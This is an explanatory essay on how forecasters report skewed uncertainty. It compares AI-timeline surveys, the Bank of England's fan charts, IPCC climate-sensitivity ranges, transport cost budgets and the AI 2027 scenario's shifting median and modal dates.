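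Surveys of AI researchers have long asked for more than one probability. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest series of such surveys since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the questions are nearly identical between editions, so the answers can be compared over time. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

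AI Impacts asks about timelines in two ways. Some respondents get fixed probabilities and say in how many years the chance of arrival will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others get fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years, and give the chance of arrival within each. Both forms should produce the same curve, but people who get fixed periods give later forecasts. In the 2016 survey, when respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 40. When others were asked for the chance within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. If the curve has the same logarithmic spread as the running example, a 30% chance within 40 years implies a 50% chance within about 68 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

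The description of the milestone makes an even bigger difference. AI Impacts asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence directly. It asks others about occupations such as truck driver and surgeon, and then about when machines could fully automate every occupation. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, so full automation should be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the 2023 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance only by 2116.

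The latest edition has the same problem. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 50% dates are now 2042 and 2098, and that the survey team doesn't know why they are so far apart, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. Perhaps going through occupations one by one reminds respondents of the jobs that are hardest to automate. The 56-year gap is too large to treat either date as "what AI researchers believe".

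AI Impacts ran this edition in December 2024 but published it in September 2026, so its forecasts predate nearly two years of rapid progress. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

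### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives only three points, so Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to them. Gamma distributions are smooth, right-skewed curves that start at zero. They choose the one that minimizes the squared differences from the three probabilities.

The choice of curve affects the result. Every gamma distribution is skewed to the right, so the fitted curve would have a longer late tail even if a respondent's own beliefs were symmetric. The fitted curve also rises to 100% eventually, so it gives "never" no probability. A gamma distribution has a thinner late tail than a lognormal with a similar centre. If a respondent gives the running example's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the fitted median is about 4.3 years instead of 4, and the 90th percentile falls from 14.4 years to about 12.

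The researchers then average the individual curves. For each year, they take the mean probability of arrival by then, and the pooled median is the year when this mean reaches 50%. It usually differs from the median of the individual medians. Suppose three experts have curves with the running example's spread but medians of 2, 4 and 40 years. The median of their medians is 4 years, while the pooled median is 5.6 years. If the most sceptical expert raises their median from 40 years to 400, the pooled median moves to 5.8 years, but the mean of the three medians rises from 15 years to 135.

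Pooling therefore works well with extreme answers, but readers can't tell from the pooled curve whether its width comes from uncertainty within each forecast or disagreement between forecasters. Engelberg and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasters. In one case, the first is certain that growth will be between 2% and 3%, and the second is certain that it will be between 3% and 4%. In the other case, both think the two ranges are equally likely. The averaged probability is 50% for each range in both cases.

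The distinction between individual uncertainty and disagreement matters for AI because, as AI Impacts notes about its 2023 results, individuals disagreed a lot. A long tail in the pooled curve could mean that most researchers think a long delay is possible, or that a minority is confident of one. Readers could tell which if surveys published the range of individual medians next to the width of a typical individual's interval.

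Summaries of these surveys often omit a date that readers need to see the skew. The abstract of the 2023 survey gives the dates for a 10% and a 50% chance but not for 90%, so readers can't tell how late the milestone might come. Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the 50% and 90% dates and omits the one for 10%.

### A median that depends on a condition

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050.

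It is easy to misread this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. But the 50% applies only to futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts give those futures an 80% chance:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(by 2050, given before 2100) × P(before 2100) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (50 ÷ 80). If the experts spread the second half of the conditional probability evenly between 2050 and 2100, it rises by 1 percentage point a year and reaches 62.5% in the middle of 2062. If they think earlier years are more likely, as in a right-skewed forecast, the date is somewhat sooner. The median without the condition is thus probably in the 2050s or very early 2060s.

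The 40% is only approximate because it multiplies two medians that may come from different people. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median date if so | Chance by 2050 if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2070 | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 2040 | 65% | 52% |
| C | 50% | 2050 | 50% | 25% |

The median answers are 80% and 2050, as in the real survey, but the median overall chance by 2050 is 28.5%, not 40%. The organizers can avoid this problem by multiplying each expert's own answers before taking the median.

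A panel's median can also hide wide disagreement. In 2025, the same institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous math problems, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the top quarter of experts put the chance at 81% or more and the bottom quarter at 30% or less.

The AI Impacts survey also set a condition, asking respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Its dates therefore leave out some of the futures in which a war or a ban delays AI by decades. Without that assumption, respondents' forecasts would presumably have a longer late tail.

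### How Metaculus handles late dates

On Metaculus, each user draws a probability curve over a range of dates. If the range has an open upper end, users can also put some probability after the last date, without having to split it between "much later" and "never".

Metaculus averages users' latest curves, with more weight on recent ones. The headline date is the median, where the averaged curve reaches 50%, and the site also displays the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Because probability beyond the end of the question's date range counts towards the total, the median isn't conditional on the milestone arriving within that range. If more than a quarter of the probability is beyond the end, the site can show only that the 75th percentile is later than the last date in the range.

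Two groups with the same beliefs could therefore publish different medians. If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel members entered their beliefs on a Metaculus question whose range ended in 2100, about 20% of the probability would fall after that year, and the headline date would be later than 2050. A reader who wants to compare the two sources has to convert one of them first.

Giving recent forecasts more weight keeps the date current, but the date can then move when different people become active. Engelberg and colleagues raised the same concern about panels of economists whose members come and go. The displayed middle half of the distribution shows skew near the median, but it leaves out the earliest and latest quarters, which include the dates that matter most to someone preparing for an unusually fast or slow arrival.

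### When a survey offers one box to tick

In a more recent survey, conducted between October 1 and 9, 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had published on AI for much less information. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% considered it impossible.

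Adding the first two groups gives 46.6%, and adding the third gives 66%, so the median respondent chose "three to five years". But the 46.6% is a share of respondents, not the probability that researchers give to AGI within two years. With only 103 respondents, its margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Since more than a fifth of respondents said that AGI had already arrived, some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AGI.

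Asking for a single choice also removes any skew from each person's answer. Suppose all 103 researchers had the beliefs in the running example and chose between "within two years", "two to five years" and "after five years". If they picked the most likely period, they would all tick "after five years", and the survey would report unanimous agreement on a long wait. If they picked the period that contains their median, they would all tick "two to five years". In both cases, readers couldn't see that every respondent gave AGI about a one-in-four chance of arriving within two years.

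## How do public institutions report uneven risks?

Surveys mostly leave readers to work out skew for themselves, but the Bank of England tried to state it as a number. From 1996, it published the inflation rate it thought most likely, the spread of other possible rates, and a measure of how far the risks leaned to one side. Outsiders could check these forecasts against the inflation figures that come out every month. The Bank has since stopped drawing charts of these forecasts, and in April 2026 it published a forecast report with no central forecast.

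### Building a fan chart

From 1993 to 1996, the Bank of England drew its inflation forecast as a line inside a shaded band. The band extended above and below the line by the average size of the Bank's errors over the previous ten years, so inflation would normally fall inside it just over half the time. But Britton, Fisher and Whitley, three of the Bank's economists, wrote in *The Inflation Report projections* (1998) that readers often took the band's edges for the highest and lowest possible rates. The band was also symmetric, so it couldn't show whether the Bank thought inflation was more likely to be above the line or below it.

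The fan chart replaced the band with shading that fades as outcomes become less likely. The Monetary Policy Committee, which has set UK interest rates since 1997, based each chart on three judgements. It first chose the most likely assumptions about the economy. Staff ran these through an economic model, and the Bank treated the resulting path as the mode. The committee then set the spread, starting from the forecast errors of the past ten years and widening or narrowing the fan if it thought the future was more or less uncertain than the past.

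The Bank's third judgement was the balance of risks, a single number for the skew. Where a risk seemed lopsided, staff ran the model again with a different assumption, and the committee gave that assumption a probability. Suppose one alternative assumption has a 30% chance and would add 1 percentage point to inflation, while another has a 20% chance and would subtract half a point. The balance of risks is then 0.3 − 0.1, or +0.2 percentage points. This is the average departure from the central path, so the Bank used it as the mean minus the mode.

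In 1997, for example, several building societies (savings and mortgage lenders owned by their members) became banks, and consumers received windfalls. The Bank of England thought people would most likely spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but that spending was much more likely to be above this amount than below it. It kept the low figure as its central assumption and treated the extra spending as an upside risk.

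A central path built this way can leave out too much, as can a scenario that always takes the most likely event. If four independent risks each have a 30% chance of adding half a point to inflation, the path includes none of them. But the most likely outcome is that exactly one occurs, so the most likely inflation rate is half a point above the central path.

### From three judgements to a curve

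To turn the judgements into probabilities, staff fitted a two-piece normal distribution. This curve joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another, wider or narrower one. The halves meet at the mode, where they have the same height. If the mode is *m*, the lower width is *σ*₁ and the upper width is *σ*₂, the height of the curve at an inflation rate *x* is proportional to:

*e*^(−(*x* − *m*)² ÷ 2*σ*₁²) below the mode

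*e*^(−(*x* − *m*)² ÷ 2*σ*₂²) above the mode

The area of each half is proportional to its width, so the chance of an outcome below the mode is *σ*₁ ÷ (*σ*₁ + *σ*₂). The mean and the variance also depend only on the mode and the two widths:

mean − mode = √(2/π) × (*σ*₂ − *σ*₁), or about 0.80 × (*σ*₂ − *σ*₁)

variance = *σ*₁ × *σ*₂ + (1 − 2/π) × (*σ*₂ − *σ*₁)²

Suppose the committee chooses a mode of 2%, a balance of risks of +0.8 points and a variance of 2.36. The widths then differ by 1 point (from the first equation) and have a product of 2 (from the second), so the lower width is 1 point and the upper width is 2 points.

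In this example, inflation has a one-third chance of falling below the mode of 2%. The median is far enough above the mode to cover another 16.7% of the probability, which is a quarter of the probability above the mode. On a bell curve, a quarter of the upper half lies within 0.32 standard deviations of the centre. The standard deviation above the mode is 2 percentage points, so the median is 2 + 0.32 × 2, or 2.64%. The mean is 2 + 0.80, or 2.80%.

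The Bank divided the fan into bands. The darkest band surrounds the mode and holds 10% of the probability, and the curve is equally high at its two edges. Each lighter pair of bands adds another 10%, and the chart leaves the last 10% blank. In the example, the darkest band runs from 1.87% to 2.25%, so it contains neither the median nor the mean. Britton and colleagues acknowledged that this can happen when the risks are heavily unbalanced.

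### Wallis's objection

Kenneth Wallis, an economist at the University of Warwick, argued in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart* (1999) that the Bank should not have used the mode as its central projection. He pointed out that monetary stability is usually defined by average inflation over a number of years, which the mode understates when the risks are mostly on the upside. If inflation independently follows the example's distribution in each of the next ten years, prices will rise by 32% on average over the decade, but someone who relies on the 2% projection will expect a rise of 22%.

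Wallis also argued that the Bank's choices make sense only if every forecast error is equally bad, regardless of size. He considered this assumption unrealistic.

He proposed a different fan, in which each band leaves equal probability above and below it. The table shows both versions for the example.

| Probability inside the band | Bank's rule: equal height at both edges | Wallis's rule: equal probability outside each edge |
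|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.87% to 2.25% | 2.44% to 2.84% |
| 50% | 1.33% to 3.35% | 1.68% to 3.77% |
| 90% | 0.36% to 5.29% | 0.56% to 5.56% |

Under the Bank's rule, inflation is twice as likely to end up above a band as below it, so readers who assume the two chances are equal will underestimate the risk of high inflation. Wallis's rule makes the two chances equal. It also moves the darkest band away from 2%, towards the side with more risk. The edges of his bands are percentiles, so unlike the Bank's, they mark the same outcomes on any scale.

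In practice, the Bank's forecasts were much less skewed than this example. *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties* (Wallis, 2004) examined 22 of the committee's one-year-ahead forecasts, with outcomes up to the end of 2003. Thirteen had an upward skew, five were symmetric and four had a downward skew. On average, the mean was 0.075 points above the mode.

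Five and a half years of quarterly outcomes couldn't show whether the committee's judgements about skew had improved its forecasts. Inflation was 0.01 points above the forecast means on average, so it was about 0.085 points above the modes, which seems to favour the means. But the errors had a standard deviation of 0.42 points, so the average of 22 errors is uncertain by at least 0.42 ÷ √22, or 0.09 points.

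The record was more informative about the spread. The middle half of the Bank's distributions should have contained about 11 of the 22 outcomes, but it contained 15. Wallis blamed the use of forecast errors from years when Britain ran monetary policy differently. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research, a think tank, made the same mistake on a larger scale. It based most of its ranges on errors going back to 1982, and the ranges became much narrower once it used only errors from 1994 onward.

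### Why Bernanke wanted to abolish the charts

In 2023, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) recommended that the Bank abolish its fan charts.

He mainly objected that the committee adjusted the width and the skew with little or no explicit basis in data. It also carried these adjustments over from one quarter to the next, so an old judgement could persist. The resulting charts gave a false sense of precision. The Bank calculated its mean forecasts from the skew, so they had the same fault, and he recommended dropping them too.

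Bernanke also found that the committee didn't systematically reconcile its charts for different variables. If it saw more risk of high inflation, it should also have changed its charts for growth and unemployment. Britton and colleagues had explained in 1998 that strong demand tends to raise both growth and inflation, so a risk of it should skew both charts upwards, while a risk of an oil shock should skew them in opposite directions. Bernanke thought that reconciling the charts accurately would take hundreds of simulations, which he considered impractical.

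Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts did little to communicate uncertainty, and the media rarely showed them.

Some of the problems he described affected the central forecast. The Bank assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by market prices. Leaving aside the extra return that investors demand for risk, those prices reflect investors' mean expectation, but the Bank used them in a forecast of the mode. The Bank also had to assume that the government would keep to its announced policies. In August 2022, it forecast high inflation and a long recession on the assumption that the government wouldn't help households with their energy bills, though most people expected that it would. Readers could predict the direction of the resulting error, but a statement about skew would not have corrected the assumption that caused it.

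Bernanke recommended replacing the charts with a regular section on uncertainty that gives the Bank's record of past errors, analyzes recent ones, and describes the balance of risks in words. He also wanted the Bank to publish selected scenarios that show what would happen if a particular risk materialized.

His criticism of the numbers is persuasive, since readers learn little from a skew of +0.3 points if the committee can't say where it came from. But he gives less weight to a drawback of verbal descriptions. Outsiders could count how often inflation landed in each band of a fan chart, as Wallis did, but they can't do that with a phrase like "the risks are on the upside".

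### 2026: scenarios, words and a missing centre

The Bank of England has since followed much of this advice, and an energy shock soon tested the new approach. The central projection in its February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) represented what most of the committee expected if neither of two risks, persistent inflation and weak demand, materialized to a meaningful degree. Readers couldn't tell from this definition whether the projection was a mode, a median or a mean.

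After a conflict in the Middle East drove up energy prices, the Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios and no central projection.

| Scenario | Energy prices | Knock-on rises in wages and other prices | Peak inflation | Inflation at the end of the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follow the futures markets | None | A little over 3.5% | A little below 2% |
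| B | Stay higher for longer | Modest | A little over 3.5% | Close to 2% |
| C | Rise sharply and stay high | Much stronger | Over 6% | About 2.5% |

Three scenarios without probabilities can mislead readers about skew. In a speech that June, *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), committee member Alan Taylor said that A and B were reasonably central, while Bank staff had placed C's energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile implied by options markets. If the peaks are 3.6%, 3.6% and 6.1%, a reader who gives the scenarios equal weight will expect a peak of 4.4%, but one who gives C a 5% weight will expect 3.7%. Taylor suggested publishing guidance on probabilities along with scenarios. He also passed on a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, that people shown an odd number of scenarios tend to assume the middle one is the central case.

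Taylor defended both the central forecast and the fan chart. He argued that staff can't build a scenario without a baseline to depart from, so the central forecast exists even when the Bank doesn't publish it. He said the same of the spread of risks: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there". He agreed that the charts had mixed statistics on past errors with ad hoc judgement, but he thought their poor reputation came mainly from mistakes in the central forecast and skew used to draw them, rather than from the idea of a fan chart.

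Taylor also described a run of forecast errors in one direction. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the Bank repeatedly lowered its inflation path and raised its estimates of unemployment and spare capacity. He attributed this partly to the market path for interest rates, which was higher than the rates investors expected because it included compensation for risk. With rates that high, the model would have predicted inflation below the 2% target. The forecasts ended near 2% only because they implied future boosts to demand, which never came. Each new forecast started from the previous one, so the distortion built up.

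If Taylor is right, this was a bias, and the Bank should have changed the number it forecast. He had criticized the market path before, so his diagnosis supports a case he was already making. Correcting for a run of errors without fixing the cause can also make a forecast worse. In February 2026, the Bank expected inflation of 2.0% in April. It was 2.8%, and energy accounted for almost all of the difference. Lowering the February projection to offset the earlier errors would have made the miss larger.

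In July, the Bank resumed publishing a central projection, this time with a milder and an adverse scenario. According to that month's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the committee judged that the risks to inflation were "tilted to the upside relative to the central projection". The Bank thus kept a central projection and stated the direction of the skew in words.

The committee didn't say how large the tilt was, and "tilted to the upside" has more than one meaning. Suppose there is a 60% chance that inflation will be 0.2 points below the projection and a 40% chance that it will be 1 point above. The average outcome is 0.28 points above the projection, so the risks are tilted upwards in the Bank's old sense. But inflation will probably be lower than projected, so a reader who takes the phrase to mean "probably higher" would be wrong.

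The committee allowed for the tilt when it set interest rates, without adjusting its forecast. It voted 6–3 to leave rates at 3.75%, and said this policy helped to insure against stronger inflation.

Later figures moved in the direction the committee had indicated. November's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) put September inflation at 3.5%, 0.4 points above the July projection. TNOnline's *BoE eleva projeções de inflação e crescimento do Reino Unido* (2026) reports that the Bank raised its inflation projection for the end of 2027 from 2.1% to 4.0%. But one success is weak evidence of skill, and readers in July could not tell whether to allow for a tilt of 0.1 points or 1.9.

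The November report again has a central projection, which the committee calls a "reasonable baseline", and two scenarios, one with higher inflation and one with weaker demand. In its summary, the committee no longer says which way the risks tilt relative to the projection.

### Climate sensitivity and construction budgets

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, shows skew through its published ranges without calling it skew. Its 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The "likely" range (at least a 66% chance) was 2.5–4°C, and the "very likely" range (at least a 90% chance) was 2–5°C. Both ranges extend twice as far above the best estimate as below it.

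Much of this skew comes from dividing by an uncertain number, as some forecasts do when they divide by a growth rate. Suppose a doubling of carbon dioxide traps an extra 3.9 watts of heat per square metre, and the Earth sheds another 1.3 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. The planet then warms by 3.9 ÷ 1.3 = 3°C. If it sheds 0.4 watts more per degree, the warming is 2.3°C, and if it sheds 0.4 watts less, the warming is 4.3°C.

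The IPCC was also more confident in the lower end of its "very likely" range than in the upper end. METR's time horizons have a similar imbalance. In its previous assessment (2013), the IPCC gave a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C but no best estimate, because different kinds of evidence pointed to different values. A forecaster undecided between two views of AI progress could likewise publish a range without a central date. The term "best estimate" is less helpful, since readers can't tell whether 3°C is a mode, a median or a mean.

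Builders of roads and railways often set budgets at a stated percentile of the possible costs, usually the 50th or the 80th, because projects tend to cost more than planned. In 2004, the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI used overruns in finished projects to work out how much Britain's Department for Transport should add to early cost estimates.

| Type of project | Addition for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Addition for an 80% chance |
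|---|---|---|
| Road | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

The rail figures include both a correction for bias and a margin for caution. If planners estimate that a line will cost £100 million, the median cost is £140 million. The first £40 million corrects for bias, because without it most projects would go over budget. The next £17 million brings the budget to the 80th percentile and protects against an unusually large overrun. By the rule for uneven costs, the 80th percentile is the right budget when a pound too little does four times as much harm as a pound too much.

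### What AI forecasters can borrow

The Bank originally labelled its central number as a mode and gave the direction and size of the skew. Forecasters of AI milestones can do the same without a track record, but they need a different measure of skew. The Bank's measure, the mean minus the mode, is infinite if there is any chance that the milestone never arrives. Forecasters can instead give the chance that the milestone comes later than the stated date, which is 84% for the mode in the running example.

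The two-piece normal is a poor choice for such dates. If we fit one to the running example by matching its mode, its median and the 16% chance of arrival before the mode, the 90th percentile is 8.9 years instead of the true 14.4, because the upper half of a bell curve falls too quickly. The fitted curve also puts nearly 2% of the probability in the past. The two-piece normal is more suitable for the logarithm of a waiting time, or for a capability that grows by doubling if the forecaster measures it in doublings.

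The Bank's early practice of recording each risk is also worth copying. A forecaster might write down a 10% chance that a chip shortage delays a milestone by five years and a 20% chance that a new training method brings it forward by one year. Readers can dispute each estimate separately, and the forecaster can later check which events happened. This would answer much of Bernanke's complaint that the skew had no visible basis.

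AI forecasters may find it easier than the Bank did to keep their forecasts consistent. Many already run a model thousands of times, and each run can produce both an arrival date and a level of capability. A simulated chip shortage will then lengthen both the tail towards late dates and the tail towards low capability.

The widths of the Bank's fan and the additions to rail budgets are much harder to copy, because they are based on many past errors, and nobody has such a record for AGI dates. Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked against outcomes, but Epoch AI's survey about 2025 provides only four comparable errors. The IPCC is a better example to follow. Nobody has observed the climate settle after a modern doubling of carbon dioxide, so the IPCC bases its ranges on several kinds of evidence, including physical processes, the warming so far and ancient climates. AI forecasters can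 similarly compare benchmark trends with expert judgement and results from real work, though these sources share more assumptions and have been tested much less.

The National Institute's ranges were too wide because they were based on errors from more turbulent years. As AI forecasters collect more errors, they will have the opposite problem if AI progress keeps speeding up, because errors from slower years will make their ranges for future capabilities too narrow.

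## What happened when AI 2027 put a most likely year in its title?

The Bank of England labelled its central number as a mode, but the media rarely showed the chart it came from. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025) had a similar problem, because its most likely year was in the title and the label identifying it as the mode was in a footnote. In the scenario, AI takes over the programming at a leading company in early 2027 and far surpasses people at every cognitive task about a year later. *AI 2027* calls this a "best guess" and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". Yet when it was published in April 2025, none of its authors had a median as early as 2027.

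### How a median became a mode

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since December 2022, according to a history of forecasts the AI Futures Project compiled later. He and Lifland used 2027 when they began the first draft in January 2024. Lifland's own median was 2038 at the time, but the authors wanted the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view. Lifland has explained that giving one person the final say seemed better than writing by committee.

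Over the next 15 months, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians moved towards each other. Lifland's moved earlier, to 2031, partly because early versions of the team's forecasting model gave shorter timelines than he expected. Kokotajlo's moved later, to 2028, in February 2025, two months before publication. He mainly credited an argument that Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing. They estimated when AI would reach the top of a benchmark of research tasks, then added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and the real job.

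By then the draft was nearly finished. Kokotajlo says the team considered setting the story a year later, but decided that this would take a lot of time and wouldn't change the implications. They would have rewritten it if they had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that the scenario's figures for computing power were easy to adjust, but changing the dates of the milestones would have been a lot of work. So the team had originally picked a median year, which was only their mode by the time they published.

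They disclosed this in the scenario's first footnote, and Kokotajlo explained it in short online posts and in an interview with the journalist Kevin Roose. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging and announced it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He wrote that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's "modal prediction (and because it would be annoying to change)".

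The main text was less clear, because a note next to the events of 2027 describes them as "roughly our median guess". The guess is about how fast AI would go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything, but a reader could easily think it is about the year. On November 22, 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note to the foreword saying that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

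### The numbers in circulation

The scenario came with a separate forecast of when AI could take over programming. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" as AI that lets an AI company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI Futures Project's next model used a somewhat easier milestone, the "automated coder", instead.

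The table shows how many different dates a writer could have cited as the authors' views. The model outputs for January 2026 are calculated from how far Lifland said he had moved his own medians away from them.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Type of number | Date (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Mode | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | All-things-considered median | 2028 |
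| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | All-things-considered median | 2031 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Model median, extending METR's time horizons | 2027 (2025 to 2039) |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Model median, benchmark plus gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | All-things-considered median | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | All-things-considered median | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
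| April 2025 | Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | All-things-considered median | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Mode | 2028 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | All-things-considered median | December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AGI | All-things-considered median | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AGI | Model output | about mid-2036 |
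| January 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | All-things-considered median | mid-2032 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Model output | about the start of 2031 |

In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was two or three years later than his model's, because he thought the model might be flawed or incomplete. But the chart that the authors mainly circulated showed the model's results, which assumed that no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply problem would interfere. A reader who saw the title and the chart, but not the table of all-things-considered forecasts, would have thought that Lifland expected the milestone sooner than he did.

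### How well did the model support 2027?

Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that 2027 was among the most likely years in all their model-based forecasts. One of their two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and assumed that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic a 40% chance, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case, the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. Any number of them would fit within 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by about the end of 2028.

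The target matters much less if each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about 1.5 months of work, and Lifland thought it would need 10 years, which is 80 times as long. With doublings that speed up this way, AI reaches Jurkovic's target after 29 months and Lifland's after 37, a gap of 8 months. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the gap is 28 months.

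A computational physicist who examined the code objected that the forecast allowed for no uncertainty in the 10% figure and had little evidence for it. Lifland still expects doublings to speed up, because an AI that beats the best people at every task should succeed however long the task is. But he told AXRP that choosing the shape of the curve is very hard and may be one of the method's two biggest limitations.

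In May 2025, a month after publication, Lifland revised the model in response to feedback. The median from his first method moved from 2027 to 2029, and the median from his second moved from 2028 to 2030. In December, the authors also disclosed an error in the code for the second method, which overstated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. Halfway to that milestone, for example, research should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The error shifted the model's median by about nine months. This was a bias, unlike the gap between Kokotajlo's mode and median, so the authors were right to correct the date.

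### How much of the delay was real?

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his usual answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The following month, the AI Futures Project published a new model that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did. A significant part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then.

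Several newspapers reported a delay. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Washington Post's was "The world has a few more years". On January 27, 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, all of the AI Futures Project, responded that the articles contained substantial errors.

The authors objected that the Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror had implied that the forecasters were once confident of 2027. They also said that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with the date the new model gave when every input was set to its median. That date came from Lifland's inputs, the default on the project's website, but the same four publications implied that it was Kokotajlo's view. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.

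The AI Futures Project didn't dispute that its timelines had become longer. It conceded that a correct comparison was "tricky" because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default. In a comment under its response, the group said it had written to every publication, but only one had replied, and that one denied making a mistake.

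The next table shows how much the choice of numbers matters. All dates are for AGI, and a date given only as a year counts as the middle of that year, which is the project's convention.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode with his mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median with his median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median with his median | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
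| Kokotajlo's mode with his median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's mode with Lifland's median | 2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |

The newspapers were therefore right that the forecasters had moved their dates later, but comparing Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median adds a year to the delay, and switching to Lifland's median adds another four. Comparing mode with mode or median with median still gives two answers for Kokotajlo, because his median moved further than his mode. Both are correct, but readers need to know which one a headline is based on.

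Kokotajlo's median would have moved later even if he had learned nothing new except that AGI had not yet arrived. If his curve had the same logarithmic spread as the running example, nine months without AGI would have moved his median about four months later. The other two years or so of the change came from him changing his mind.

A model's output can also change more than its author's own view does. The new model's date for automated coding was three to five years later than the old one's, but Lifland's all-things-considered median moved only about two years, from 2030 to mid-2032. He had already allowed for much of the old model's bias toward early dates. His view changed slightly more than those two medians suggest, since the newer milestone is easier to reach.

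### The medians move earlier again

The project's April 2026 update moved the AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and roughly mid-2033 for Lifland.

August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) introduced a method that forecasts automated coding from how much AI speeds up programming. Each author chose how to weight it and two other methods. The resulting dates were slightly earlier again, but they aren't directly comparable with January's because they don't account for a possible deliberate slowdown.

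By late November, Kokotajlo thought an intelligence explosion before 2029 was more likely than not. This implies a median no later than 2028, which was his median when *AI 2027* came out. The milestone's wording differs slightly, so the comparison is rough, but most or all of the delay that newspapers reported in January seems to have disappeared within the year.

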